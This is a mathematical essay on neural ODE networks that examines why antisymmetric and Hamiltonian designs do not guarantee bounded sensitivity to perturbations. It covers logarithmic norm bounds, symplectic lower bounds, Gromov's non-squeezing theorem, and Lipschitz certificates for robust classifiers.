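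The network y' = tanh(Ay + b(t)), with a fixed antisymmetric matrix A, can produce these Jacobians. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and 1/4 at about 1.32. For any one chosen input, the biases can hold the argument of tanh at (0, 1.32) during the first quarter period and at (1.32, 0) during the second. Small perturbations of that input then grow fourfold per cycle.

Eigenvalues with slightly negative real parts would not prevent this growth. Subtracting 0.1 from the diagonal entries of M₁ and M₂ gives every eigenvalue a real part of −0.1, but the cycle still multiplies one perturbation by about 2.1.

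Conversely, a large time-varying system can be stable even though some of its eigenvalues have positive real parts at every moment. *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?* (Ferraro, Grilletta and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems, in which the unstable directions keep shifting, so no perturbation stays in one long enough to grow without bound.

### Neighbouring loops in a planar tanh network

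The linear example relies on well-timed biases. Galimberti and colleagues found a counterexample with constant weights and no biases at all:

y₁' = −tanh(y₂), y₂' = tanh(y₁).

The simplest Hamiltonian network, y' = J·tanh(y), where J has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), is also antisymmetric. *Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proves that its trajectories are closed loops, so the state stays bounded and the origin is Lyapunov stable.

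At the state (2, 0), the slopes of tanh are about 0.07 and 1, and the Jacobian Df has rows (0, −1) and (0.07, 0). Its eigenvalues are about ±0.27i. The squared length of a perturbation v changes at the rate 2vᵀDf·v, which depends only on the symmetric part of the Jacobian, (Df + Dfᵀ)/2. At (2, 0), the eigenvalues of this symmetric part are about ±0.46, so a perturbation in the direction (1, −1) is growing at a rate of about 0.46, while one in the direction (1, 1) is shrinking at the same rate.

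These rates change as the state moves, and much of the growth on one part of the loop could cancel on another. Differences in timing between loops persist, however. Galimberti and colleagues proved that loops with more energy take longer to complete. These loops are longer, but the state's speed is bounded because tanh never exceeds 1. One loop takes about 6.3 units of time near the origin, 7.7 through (1, 0), 11.0 through (2, 0), and 14.8 through (3, 0).

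Take the input (2, 0) and move it outward by a small amount δ. The new trajectory follows a slightly larger loop, which takes about 3.7δ longer. When the original trajectory returns to (2, 0), the perturbed one has not quite arrived. It is moving at a speed of about 0.96 there, so it lags by roughly 3.5δ. It loses the same distance on the next loop, and again on each one after that. After n loops, the sensitivity matrix is approximately

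Φ = [[1, 0], [−3.5n, 1]].

This is a shear, like the layers of a symplectic network, and its norm grows in proportion to the number of loops. For this input, the sensitivity at depth T is about T/3. After 100 loops, at a depth of about 1,100, it is roughly 350.

Galimberti and colleagues reached the same conclusion without deriving a rate. However small the perturbation γ, the two trajectories eventually drift so far out of phase that they are D apart, where D is the diameter of the loop. The ratio of the final to the initial distance is then D/γ, which grows without limit as γ shrinks. In their simulation with γ = 0.005, the ratio climbed and then levelled off, as it must for a perturbation of fixed size. On the loop through (2, 0), a perturbation of that size would take about 300 circuits to put the two states on opposite sides, about 800 times as far apart as they began.

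The state stays bounded, the energy is constant and the eigenvalues are imaginary everywhere, but the sensitivity to the initial state is unbounded. None of the loops is Lyapunov stable as a solution in time, because every trajectory on a loop has a neighbour that eventually drifts to the other side of the loop. Only the equilibrium at the origin is stable in this sense. Haber and Ruthotto's remark that an antisymmetric weight matrix preserves distances is therefore badly wrong for this network at large depths.

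At realistic depths, the growth can be small. One loop from (2, 0) multiplies the worst perturbation by only 3.8 and takes 110 layers at a step size of 0.1. But larger weights make the loops faster. With K = 5I instead of K = I, the equation becomes y' = 5J·tanh(5y), and the corresponding loop takes 0.44 units of time instead of 11. The image classifier that Galimberti and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had 18 Hamiltonian layers with h = 0.1, for a total time of 1.8. In that time, the planar network with K = 5I would complete four loops and multiply one perturbation by about 14.

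### Why slowing the dynamics does not help

Chang and colleagues' conjecture concerned fixed weights and a slowly varying state. The planar network can meet both conditions. Multiply its vector field by a small constant ε:

y' = εJ·tanh(y).

With ε = 0.01, the state moves 100 times more slowly and the Jacobian changes 100 times more slowly relative to its own size. But the trajectories trace the same loops, and each loop adds the same shear as before. The sensitivity at depth T equals the original network's sensitivity at depth εT, so slowing the network delays the growth but does not bound it as depth increases. Galimberti and colleagues concluded that there is no direct link between how fast the Jacobian varies and whether the sensitivity stays bounded.

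Slow change does guarantee stability in some systems, and *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) explains when. Suppose y' = M(t)y, and diagonalise the matrix at each moment as M = PΛP⁻¹. In the coordinates z = P⁻¹y, the equation becomes

z' = (Λ − P⁻¹P')z.

The extra term P⁻¹P' appears because the eigenvectors turn, and it is small if they turn slowly. When every eigenvalue has a real part below a fixed negative number, a small enough extra term cannot overcome the decay, so the system remains stable.

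Imaginary eigenvalues provide no decay to offset the extra term P⁻¹P'. Slowing the network does not make this term smaller relative to Λ. The eigenvectors depend on the state, which moves at a speed proportional to ε, so P⁻¹P' shrinks in proportion to ε, and so do the eigenvalues in Λ.

Some later work treats eigenvalues more cautiously. In *Stability-Informed Initialization of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Westny, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) choose starting weights so that the eigenvalues of the linearised network lie in a stable region. They note that stability of the linearised system does not imply stability of the nonlinear one, or even of a linear system that changes with time. Their method does not need such a guarantee because it uses eigenvalues only to set the weights before training.

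### Exponential growth and chaos

The planar network's sensitivity grows only linearly because conservation of energy confines each state to a curve. Nearby states on neighbouring loops can drift apart along the loops but not across them. In a Hamiltonian system with four or more coordinates, conservation of energy confines each state only to a surface of at least three dimensions, where trajectories can separate in more complicated ways. If the weights vary with time, a state can leave its original curve even in a planar system, because the energy is no longer constant.

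Such systems can be chaotic, meaning trajectories stay in a bounded region while typical small differences between them grow exponentially. The double pendulum, described by two angles and two momenta, is an example at high energies.

Symplectic layers can be chaotic with only two coordinates. Apply semi-implicit Euler to a simple pendulum:

p_{j+1} = p_j − h·sin(q_j), q_{j+1} = q_j + h·p_{j+1}.

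This is a network with identical layers and a sine activation. After rescaling p, it is also the Chirikov standard map, a textbook model of chaos. For small h, most trajectories stay close to smooth curves, like those of a real pendulum. If q is treated as an angle, chaotic trajectories can reach arbitrarily large momenta once h exceeds about 0.99. This threshold is still within the linear stability condition at the bottom of the swing, h < 2. At h = 3, a typical perturbation grows about 4.5-fold per layer, although each layer preserves area exactly.

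The difference between linear and exponential growth is large even at moderate depths. At T = 100, the planar tanh network multiplies the worst perturbation of the input (2, 0) by a few dozen. The alternating linear system, whose eigenvalues are also imaginary throughout, reaches a factor of more than a billion. Neither example shows that trained Hamiltonian classifiers are chaotic, since their depth is finite and training may favour weights that keep the growth modest. But a certificate has to rule out large growth for every input, and the Hamiltonian structure does not.

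Galimberti and colleagues do prove an upper bound for the general Hamiltonian network:

‖Φ‖ ≤ √n·e^(QT), where Q = S√n·max‖K‖²‖J‖.

S is an upper limit on the activation slope, and the maximum is taken over all times from 0 to T. The bound applies to every input, and it led them to penalise large K and J during training. But it allows exponential growth, and its exponent depends on the size of the weights and is no smaller when J is antisymmetric.

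### Bounds from the symmetric part of the Jacobian

A correct test uses the eigenvalues of the symmetric part. Meunier and colleagues state it as follows. Suppose that at each time t, for every state y, all eigenvalues of the symmetric part of Df(y, t) lie between α(t) and β(t). Then any two trajectories y and z satisfy

‖y(0) − z(0)‖·e^(∫α) ≤ ‖y(T) − z(T)‖ ≤ ‖y(0) − z(0)‖·e^(∫β),

where both integrals run from 0 to T.

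The proof is short. Let d = y − z. The squared distance changes at the rate

d/dt ‖d‖² = 2dᵀ(f(y, t) − f(z, t)).

The difference f(y, t) − f(z, t) equals the average of the Jacobian along the straight line from z to y, multiplied by d. The rate of change of ‖d‖² is therefore the average of 2dᵀDf·d along that line. Only the symmetric part of each Jacobian contributes to this average, because dᵀBd = 0 for every antisymmetric B. Its contribution is between 2α‖d‖² and 2β‖d‖². So the logarithm of the distance changes at a rate between α and β, and integrating from 0 to T gives the result.

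The proof works for perturbations of any size, however fast the Jacobian changes. But the bounds must hold at all states, or at least on a region that contains the lines between the trajectories.

The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian in Euclidean distance. It is never smaller than the largest real part of the eigenvalues, as *Criterion for robustness of global asymptotic stability to perturbations* (2019) notes, and its time integral gives a bound on the sensitivity of a linear system without requiring a solution of the equation. For M₁ and M₂ with a = 1/4, the logarithmic norm is 0.375, so the growth factor over one cycle is at most e^(0.375·2π), or about 10.6. The actual factor is 4. Using the real parts of the eigenvalues, which are zero, would give an incorrect prediction of no growth.

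For an antisymmetric network, the entry of the symmetric part in row i and column j is

a_ij·(d_i − d_j)/2,

where d_i and d_j are the slopes of the two units. The diagonal entries are zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero. Either they all vanish or at least one is positive. As soon as two units joined by a nonzero weight have different slopes, some perturbation is growing at that moment.

The same formula limits the growth. If all slopes lie between 0 and 1, as they do for tanh, the logarithmic norm is at most ‖A‖/2. To see why, note that subtracting I/2 from D leaves DA − AD unchanged and gives a diagonal matrix of norm at most 1/2. The sensitivity is therefore at most

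e^(‖A‖T/2)

for constant A. If A varies between layers, the integral of ‖A(t)‖ replaces ‖A‖T. This is the square root of the general Lipschitz bound e^(‖A‖T), so the antisymmetric structure helps, but the bound still grows exponentially with depth. Keeping it below 2 requires ‖A‖T to be less than about 1.4.

The planar tanh network shows how much the bounds differ. The table uses the time of one loop through (2, 0), T ≈ 11.

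| Bound or value | Largest stretching factor |
|---|---|
| Galimberti and colleagues' general bound | 7.7 million |
| Lipschitz bound, e^T | 58,000 |
| Logarithmic norm bound, e^(T/2) | 240 |
| Actual value for the input (2, 0) | 3.8 |

The first three apply to every input, while the last applies to only one. Even so, much of the gap comes from adding up the worst instantaneous rate at every moment, although no single perturbation grows at that rate around the whole loop. Numerical methods can give tighter bounds for a particular trained network.

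A positive logarithmic norm therefore permits growth but does not prove that it lasts. Its value also depends on the measure of distance. While D is constant, the weighted length √(yᵀD⁻¹y) stays constant under DA, and the logarithmic norm in that measure is zero. The curves of constant weighted length are the ellipses of the linear counterexample. When D changes, the appropriate weights change with it, so this weighted length does not provide a single measure that works along the whole trajectory.

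Euclidean distances would stay exactly constant if the Jacobian itself were antisymmetric at every state. Haber and Ruthotto described their aim as constructing "force fields whose Jacobians are antisymmetric", but the Jacobian of their network is DA, which is usually not antisymmetric. No smooth activation can make it antisymmetric everywhere while keeping the vector field nonlinear, because Meunier and colleagues proved that a twice differentiable vector field with an antisymmetric Jacobian everywhere must be linear, apart from a constant term. In the second derivative of the k-th component with respect to coordinates i and j, swapping i and j changes nothing, while swapping j and k reverses the sign because the Jacobian is antisymmetric. Alternating these swaps six times restores the original order but reverses the sign three times, so every second derivative equals its own negative and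 must be zero.

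## Why energy-conserving flows cannot shrink every perturbation

A short proof shows that a flow with a conservation law cannot shrink every perturbation at the same time. Perturbations can still grow in a nonlinear network.

### A lower bound on sensitivity

In the Hamiltonian network y' = JKᵀσ(Ky + b), the Jacobian is Df = JS, where S = KᵀDK is symmetric. Suppose the structure matrix J is the same at every depth, while K and b may vary. Let Φ = ∂y(T)/∂y(s) be the sensitivity of the output to the state at time s. Moving s slightly later removes the first small step of the path, so

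dΦ/ds = −Φ·Df = −ΦJS.

Since Jᵀ = −J, the product rule gives

d/ds (ΦJΦᵀ) = −ΦJSJΦᵀ + ΦJSJΦᵀ = 0.

At s = T, Φ is the identity matrix and the product equals J. Therefore, for every s,

ΦJΦᵀ = J.

Galimberti and colleagues adapted this proof from a theorem of Poincaré. Their experiments on planar data use the standard J, which has zeros in its diagonal blocks and −I and I in its off-diagonal blocks. Its inverse is −J, so inverting both sides of the identity gives ΦᵀJΦ = J, which means Φ is symplectic. For other choices of J, the identity makes Φᵀ symplectic instead.

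The lower bound follows by taking Euclidean norms:

‖J‖ = ‖ΦJΦᵀ‖ ≤ ‖Φ‖²·‖J‖.

If J is not zero, dividing by ‖J‖ gives ‖Φ‖ ≥ 1. This bound holds regardless of the depth, the size of the weights or how fast they vary.

Galimberti and colleagues state the bound for every sub-multiplicative norm, meaning one with ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖·‖B‖. Their proof also requires Φ and Φᵀ to have the same norm, which isn't true for some sub-multiplicative norms. The bound still holds for those norms, because Φ always has an eigenvalue of absolute value at least 1, and a sub-multiplicative norm of a matrix is at least as large as the absolute value of each of its eigenvalues.

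### The same bound for layers

The identity survives semi-implicit Euler, which updates p first and then uses the new p to update q. The derivative of the p update has block rows

(I, −hXᵀS_q) and (0, I), with S_q = K_qᵀD_qK_q,

where D_q holds the activation slopes for that update and X is the lower left block of J. Putting this matrix in place of Φ in ΦJΦᵀ reproduces J, except that the upper left block becomes −hXᵀS_qX + hXᵀS_qX. This is zero because S_q is symmetric. The q update works the same way.

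If two layers have derivatives Φ₁ and Φ₂ that satisfy the identity, then so does their product:

Φ₂Φ₁JΦ₁ᵀΦ₂ᵀ = Φ₂JΦ₂ᵀ = J.

The bound ‖Φ‖ ≥ 1 therefore holds for any number of layers and any step size, even steps large enough to make the layers unstable. Galimberti and colleagues treat time as an additional coordinate to prove the same bound for layers that update p implicitly.

### Gradients and perturbations

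Φ carries perturbations forward and Φᵀ carries gradients backward, so the bound ‖Φ‖ ≥ 1 affects both. It rules out vanishing gradients, but it also means that at every input there is some direction in which a small perturbation of the state does not shrink. A designer cannot have the first property without the second. These networks therefore cannot be contracting, since contraction would push ‖Φ‖ below 1 at a large enough depth.

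Galimberti and colleagues trained a 32-layer semi-implicit network on the two half-moons and measured the norm of the sensitivity of the output to each layer. These norms stayed between 1 and 11 over 960 training steps. In the plain 32-layer network that failed on the same data, only the last few layers still had norms clearly above zero after 400 steps.

The bound applies only to the largest stretching factor, so some gradients can still shrink. If Φ doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another, a gradient pointing along the second is halved. When the same map is repeated, that gradient shrinks exponentially while the norm of the composed map grows exponentially.

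### Paired singular values

A matrix stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions by factors called its singular values, and the largest of these is its norm. For the standard J, they come in pairs σ and 1/σ. *Introduction to the symplectic group Sp(2)* (2025) gives a short proof. Let E be a direction that Φ stretches by σ, so that ΦᵀΦE = σ²E. The matrix M = ΦᵀΦ is itself symplectic, so MJM = J. Applying both sides to E gives

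σ²·M(JE) = JE.

So Φ stretches the direction JE by 1/σ. This direction is perpendicular to E, because EᵀJE = 0. In the planar tanh network of the previous section, for example, one loop from (2, 0) multiplies one perturbation by about 3.8 and another by about 0.27.

*Matrix decompositions in Quantum Optics* (2024) describes how every symplectic matrix factors into three symplectic matrices. The first and last preserve all lengths, while the middle one multiplies one coordinate in each pair by γ and the other by 1/γ. The value of γ can be different for each pair and is independent of the others.

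Because the singular values come in reciprocal pairs, the smallest is 1/‖Φ‖, so no gradient can shrink by more than a factor of ‖Φ‖. In the 32-layer network, the norms never exceeded 11, so no gradient shrank by more than a factor of 11. Keeping every gradient from shrinking too much therefore requires an upper bound on sensitivity, as does a robustness certificate.

For other choices of J, the stretching factors may not come in reciprocal pairs. Suppose J couples three pairs of coordinates with strengths 1, 4 and 64. A map that sends the first pair to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first can satisfy ΦJΦᵀ = J with stretching factors of 2, 4 and 1/8. None of these factors is the reciprocal of another, but their product is still 1.

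### Conservation of volume

That product is the factor by which Φ changes volumes, and it stays at 1 in a much wider class of networks. The determinant of a sensitivity matrix obeys

(det Φ)' = tr(Df)·det Φ,

where the trace tr(Df), the sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian, is the divergence of the vector field. In an antisymmetric network y' = σ(Ay + b), the i-th diagonal entry is d_i·a_ii, the slope of unit i times a diagonal entry of A. Every a_ii is zero, so the divergence is zero at every state and the determinant stays at 1. This holds even if A and b change with depth, if A has no inverse, or if the number of coordinates is odd.

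The general Hamiltonian network also has zero divergence, because the trace of an antisymmetric matrix times a symmetric one is zero. This holds even if J varies with depth. The second-order network y'' = σ(Ky + b) has zero divergence for any K, because when it is written as y' = z, z' = σ(Ky + b), neither half of the state affects its own rate of change. The recurrent network of Rusch and colleagues therefore preserves volume, although in general it lacks the energy they assigned to it.

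Physicists call the Hamiltonian case Liouville's theorem. *Symplectic Non-Squeezing Theorems, Quantization of Integrable Systems, and Quantum Uncertainty* points out that the theorem holds for any vector field with zero divergence, not only Hamiltonian ones.

If the singular values of Φ multiply to 1, the largest is at least 1, so ‖Φ‖ ≥ 1 even if J is not constant. This closes a gap in the universal approximation result of Zakwan and colleagues, whose construction changes J from layer to layer. Apart from constant shifts, their layers are shears, which preserve volume. Their claim of non-vanishing gradients therefore also holds for the weights in this construction, in the sense that ‖Φ‖ never falls below 1.

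Forward Euler layers do not preserve volume, but they never shrink it if the activation is nondecreasing. The eigenvalues of JS are then zero or come in imaginary pairs ±iω, so the determinant of I + hJS is a product of factors 1 + h²ω², each at least 1. The determinant is therefore at least 1, so forward Euler cannot bring ‖Φ‖ below 1, although it can make gradients explode faster.

Volume preservation allows a more uneven split between shrinking and stretching than symplecticity does. A volume-preserving map of 100 coordinates could shrink 99 directions by 1% each and stretch the remaining one by a factor of 2.7. If the map is symplectic with the standard J, at least 50 of its 100 singular values must be 1 or more.

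Even in the lopsided case, random noise does not shrink on average. If a perturbation of length 1 points in a random direction, its expected squared length afterward is the average of the squared singular values. This average is at least their geometric mean, which is 1.

An undamped network of this kind also has no attracting equilibrium. If every trajectory from some ball of starting states converged to a single point, more than half of the ball's volume would eventually lie inside any smaller ball around that point. This is impossible when the smaller ball has less than half the volume of the first, because the flow preserves volume. The equilibria of these networks can therefore be Lyapunov stable, like the origin of the planar tanh network, but never asymptotically stable.

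### Why non-expansive means linear

A volume-preserving network can also be non-expansive, but only if its flow map is linear, as it is for the rotation y₁' = y₂, y₂' = −y₁.

Suppose the flow map F of a volume-preserving network is non-expansive. The singular values of its derivative are then at most 1 at every state. Their product is 1 because F preserves volume, so they all equal 1 and the derivative preserves lengths. The derivative of the inverse of F therefore preserves lengths too, and integrating it along the straight line between two points shows that the inverse cannot increase their distance either. F therefore preserves every distance, which makes it an isometry.

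An isometry of Euclidean space must be affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The midpoint of two points is the only point that lies half their distance from each. Since F preserves distances, it must send midpoints to midpoints. Repeated halving and continuity then show that it maps straight lines to straight lines at constant speed, so

F(y) = Qy + c,

where Q preserves lengths.

Every nonlinear volume-preserving flow map therefore stretches some small perturbation of some state. The argument also works inside small balls, so a volume-preserving network that is non-expansive throughout a connected open region is affine there.

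Meunier and colleagues' result about antisymmetric Jacobians is the instantaneous version of this one. If a network never increases a distance at any moment, the symmetric part of its Jacobian has no positive eigenvalues. In a volume-preserving network, these eigenvalues sum to zero, so they are all zero and the Jacobian is antisymmetric everywhere. Their theorem then implies that the vector field is linear plus a constant.

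The result for flow maps also covers networks in which distances grow for a while and shrink again before the output. For example, an antisymmetric tanh network without biases could use weights A for the first half of its depth and −A for the second half, which would exactly undo the first. The flow map would then be the identity, even though the vector field is nonlinear. To compute anything nonlinear, the network has to make some distances larger at the output than at the input.

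The required stretching may be very small. For the antisymmetric tanh network, the bound e^(‖A‖T/2) from the previous section limits sensitivity to about 1.01 when ‖A‖T = 0.02. A Lipschitz constant of 1.01 is almost as useful for a certificate as 1, but a network with so little total motion barely changes its input. A nonlinear flow must shrink volume somewhere to be strictly non-expansive. Meunier and colleagues achieve this by adding the downhill gradient of a convex function to an antisymmetric linear term.

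### Gromov's non-squeezing theorem

The lower bound so far concerns one unspecified direction. For the standard J, a deeper theorem shows that the problem cannot be confined to a few coordinates. The standard J groups the coordinates into conjugate pairs (p_j, q_j). If an attacker can perturb the full initial state by any vector of length up to r, the possible starting states fill a ball of radius r, which the network deforms into the set of reachable outputs.

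Mikhail Gromov proved the non-squeezing theorem in 1985. Wiggins (2026), in *Symplectic Widths and Filters in Classical Reaction Dynamics*, applies it to chemical reactions. Take a cylinder consisting of all states with

p₁² + q₁² ≤ R²,

where the other coordinates can have any value. If a symplectic map sends a ball of radius r into this cylinder, then r ≤ R.

Volume preservation alone does not prevent a map from squeezing a ball into a thinner cylinder, because the cylinder has infinite volume. With coordinates in the order (p₁, q₁, p₂, q₂), the matrix diag(1/10, 1/10, 10, 10) has determinant 1 and squeezes a ball of radius 1 into a cylinder of radius 0.1. This matrix is not symplectic, and by Gromov's theorem no symplectic map, linear or nonlinear, can squeeze the ball this way.

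Whether a symplectic map can shrink the area of the ball's shadow depends on the plane. The matrix diag(1/10, 10, 1/10, 10) is symplectic, and it reduces the ball's shadow on the plane of p₁ and p₂ to a disk of radius 0.1. Its shadow on the plane of p₁ and q₁ becomes a long ellipse with the original area, π. *How classical is the quantum universe?* (2008) explains that when a ball of radius r is deformed this way, its shadow on a conjugate plane never has an area less than πr², while its shadow on any other coordinate plane can become arbitrarily small.

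For a Hamiltonian network with the standard J, the cylinder can be centred on the unperturbed output. The theorem then implies that, for each conjugate pair, some perturbation of length at most r moves that pair by at least r. If an attacker can change the full state by up to 0.1, no choice of weights or depth can keep even one output pair within a disk of radius 0.09.

The identity ΦJΦᵀ = J prevents the flow from shrinking every very small perturbation. Let u and w be the rows of Φ that produce p_j and q_j. Then uᵀJw is 1 or −1, and because the standard J preserves lengths, ‖u‖·‖w‖ ≥ 1. At least one row therefore has length 1 or more, so the corresponding output coordinate has a sensitivity of at least 1 to some perturbation. Gromov's theorem extends the conclusion to perturbations of any size, where the linear approximation can fail.

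*Coarse-graining and symplectic non-squeezing* (2021) notes that the ball's shadow on two or more conjugate pairs together keeps at least its original volume under linear symplectic maps, but not necessarily under nonlinear ones. Wiggins cautions that the area of a shadow can grow, shrink or oscillate, and that the theorem does not identify where individual trajectories go. For a classifier, the theorem gives no way to find a harmful perturbation, and a perturbation that moves a conjugate pair may leave the predicted class unchanged.

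Non-squeezing also limits what these networks can compute. *On the Energy Minimizing Problem in Plasma Dynamics* (2026) notes that, by the non-squeezing theorem, symplectic maps cannot in general approximate volume-preserving ones. For example, a Hamiltonian network with the standard J cannot approximate the volume-preserving map diag(1/10, 1/10, 10, 10) arbitrarily well on the full state, however many layers it has. The universal approximation theorem does not conflict with this, because Zakwan and colleagues feed the input into one half of the state and read the output from the other half.

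### Networks that use half the state

The lower bounds assume that perturbations can be in any direction of the full state and that the whole final state matters. Many designs satisfy neither condition. Haber and Ruthotto's paired network starts with the input in y and zeros in z, so an attacker can change only the initial y. Galimberti and colleagues do the same with p and q for their planar data.

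Consider a single conjugate pair (p, q) and the symplectic flow map

diag(1/2, 2).

The map (p, q) → (p/2, 2q) has norm 2, but if every input has the form (p, 0), it halves every perturbation available to the attacker. If inputs fill the whole plane but the classifier uses only the first coordinate, the map still halves any perturbation that affects the classification, because the classifier ignores the coordinate that doubles.

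Following this map with a quarter rotation, which sends (p, q) to (−q, p), gives a combined map that sends (p, q) to (−2q, p/2). If the initial p is the input, the initial q is zero, and the classifier reads only the final q, as in the universal approximation theorem, then the output is p/2, so the map from input to output is a contraction. The full map still stretches perturbations of the initial q by a factor of 2, but the attacker cannot change the initial q, and the stretched perturbation ends up in the final p, which the classifier does not read.

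An antisymmetric network can produce this kind of squeeze. In the previous section's alternating example, with a smaller slope of 1/2, each cycle multiplies perturbations by −diag(1/2, 2). After ten cycles, ‖Φ‖ is 1,024, but if the input enters through the first coordinate and the loss depends only on that coordinate, the gradient reaching the input has shrunk by a factor of 1,024. The exception thus weakens both consequences of the lower bound, since a network can suppress perturbations and useful gradients can vanish.

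The universal approximation theorem shows that half-state networks can approximate a function that halves all distances and one that ignores its input, so no positive lower bound on sensitivity can hold for all such networks.

Whether every input perturbation can shrink can depend on which coordinates hold the input. In *Dynamics of Symplectic SubVolumes*, Maruskin, Scheeres and Bloch (2007) showed that if a set of initial states lies along complete conjugate pairs, its volume, measured in its own dimension, cannot fall below its initial value. If a four-coordinate network receives a two-dimensional input as (p₁, q₁), with p₂ = q₂ = 0, a small patch of inputs therefore keeps at least its original area, and some input perturbation does not shrink in the full final state. This guarantee no longer applies if the same input is fed into (p₁, p₂).

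Even an input that fills a complete pair can lose sensitivity if the classifier also reads only one pair. Maruskin and colleagues show that the signed areas of the patch's projections onto all the conjugate planes add up to its original area, but a single projection can be smaller. For example, a symplectic rotation that mixes two pairs equally preserves the total length of perturbations to the first pair, but only about 71% of that length appears in the first pair at the output.

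Most learned input layers will fall between these extremes. Let u and w be perpendicular unit perturbations that the input layer can produce, and let c = |uᵀJw|. For the standard J, c is 1 if they span a conjugate plane and 0 if they point along p₁ and p₂. Since Φ preserves this quantity,

c = |(Φu)ᵀJ(Φw)| ≤ ‖Φu‖·‖Φw‖,

so at least one of them ends with length √c or more. If c = 1/4, for example, the flow cannot shrink both to less than half their original length.

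These restrictions weaken lower bounds on sensitivity but not upper bounds. If the input layer copies its input into p and the classifier uses only q, the output's sensitivity to the input is the norm of one block of Φ. That norm can be far below 1 but cannot exceed ‖Φ‖.

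## When an undamped network has a certificate

A network without damping can still have a certificate. A certificate needs an upper bound on ‖Φ‖, and although the conservation laws supply only lower bounds, the size of the weights always gives some upper bound. One family of undamped layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 at every depth.

### What Lyapunov stability leaves out

Suppose a prediction is safe as long as the final state moves by less than ε. Lyapunov stability then guarantees that some radius δ > 0 is safe, but the definition does not give its value.

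The δ that keeps a state within a given ε depends on the weights. In the Hamiltonian system y₁' = y₂, y₂' = −ω²y₁, the quantity ω²y₁² + y₂² is constant, so the origin is Lyapunov stable for every ω > 0. With ω = 0.001, a state that starts at (0, δ) reaches (1000δ, 0) before it turns back. Keeping it within ε = 1 therefore requires a δ of at most 0.001, and a smaller ω requires a smaller δ.

At a fixed depth, a suitable δ always exists, because the flow map of any neural ODE with a Lipschitz vector field is continuous. Every input with a positive margin therefore has some positive radius, whether or not its trajectory is stable. In the planar tanh network, none of the loops is Lyapunov stable as a solution in time, yet the network's sensitivity is at most e^(T/2). At T = 1, with an output layer of Lipschitz constant 1, a margin of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.43.

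### Bounds computed from the weights

Galimberti and colleagues proved a bound of √n·e^(QT) for Hamiltonian networks, where Q = s√n·max‖K‖²‖J‖ and s is the largest activation slope. This bound is looser than it needs to be. With n = 64 coordinates, s = 1, and matrices K and J of norm 1, Q is 8, so the bound at T = 1 is 8e⁸, or about 24,000. A margin of 1 then gives a certified radius of 0.00003.

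Both factors of √n are avoidable. One enters because the proof bounds the norm of the slope matrix D by s√n, using an inequality that covers any matrix with columns of length at most s. But D is diagonal, so its norm is just its largest entry, which is at most s. The other enters because the proof bounds each column of Φ separately and then recombines them. Applying the same argument to ‖Φ‖ directly gives

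‖Φ‖ ≤ exp(s·‖K‖²·‖J‖·T),

which is 2.7 in the example instead of 24,000.

As in an antisymmetric network, antisymmetry halves the exponent if the activation never decreases. The Jacobian is JS with S = KᵀDK, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and s‖K‖². Subtracting ½s‖K‖²·I from S, as the earlier proof subtracted I/2 from D, bounds the logarithmic norm by ½s‖K‖²‖J‖, so

‖Φ‖ ≤ exp(½·s·‖K‖²·‖J‖·T).

If the weights vary with depth, the integral of s‖K‖²‖J‖ over depth replaces the product s‖K‖²‖J‖T. The table again uses norms of 1 and assumes input and output layers with Lipschitz constant 1.

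| Depth T | Upper bound on ‖Φ‖ | Certified radius for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 148 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 22,000 | 0.00003 |

The smallest radius that researchers usually report for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.14, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation of this size can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each. Certifying this radius with a margin of 1 requires L ≤ 5, so s‖K‖²‖J‖T must be at most about 3.2. In the planar tanh network, this limit allows about half a turn around the origin.

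A shallow Hamiltonian classifier could meet this condition without damping. The CIFAR-10 network of Galimberti and colleagues has a total time of 1.8, which gives a bound of e^0.9, or about 2.5, if the norms are 1. Discretising it into 18 forward Euler layers with h = 0.1 raises the bound only to about 2.6. But training may not keep the norms that small, because their penalty on K and J discourages large weights without capping them. A certificate would therefore have to use the norms of the trained network.

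No better bound in terms of these norms is possible when the weights vary with depth. Suppose J is a quarter turn of the plane, σ is tanh, the biases are zero, and the only nonzero row of K is u = (cos(t/2), sin(t/2)), a unit vector that turns slowly with depth. The origin is an equilibrium, and the Jacobian there is Juuᵀ, whose eigenvalues are both zero at all times. A small perturbation that starts 45 degrees ahead of u grows at the rate ½ and turns at the same speed as u, so it stays 45 degrees ahead. By T = 20 it has grown by a factor of about 22,000, the most the bound allows. Hamiltonian structure alone therefore gives no upper bound on the growth of perturbations that holds for all weights and depths.

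A particular trained network may be far less sensitive than its weights allow. Galimberti and colleagues measured sensitivity norms in a 32-layer network, and the largest was 11. If someone proved that the norm never exceeds 11 for any input, a margin of 1 would have a certified radius of 0.064. Measurements at individual states cannot prove this. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so no efficient general method is known.

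Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, derive its certified radius from a Lipschitz argument:

(σ/2)·(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes under the noise and Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. This works for any network, Hamiltonian or not. However, the certificate covers the vote and not the original network, it holds only with high probability because the votes are a sample, and each prediction takes many runs.

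### Linear antisymmetric flows as layers

The linear flow y' = Ay with A antisymmetric needs none of these limits on depth or weights. It is an isometry, so L = 1 for every T and every A, and a margin of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.71.

We can use this flow as a layer by setting A = K − Kᵀ, as Haber and Ruthotto did, and learning K. Running the flow for one unit of time multiplies the state by the matrix exponential e^A. The transpose of e^A is e^(−A), which is also its inverse, so e^A is orthogonal and preserves lengths.

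The exponential is expensive to compute for large matrices, and not every cheaper approximation preserves lengths. Meunier and colleagues recommend the midpoint rule, which evaluates the vector field halfway between the old state x and the new state z:

z = x + A(x + z)/2, or z = (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2)x.

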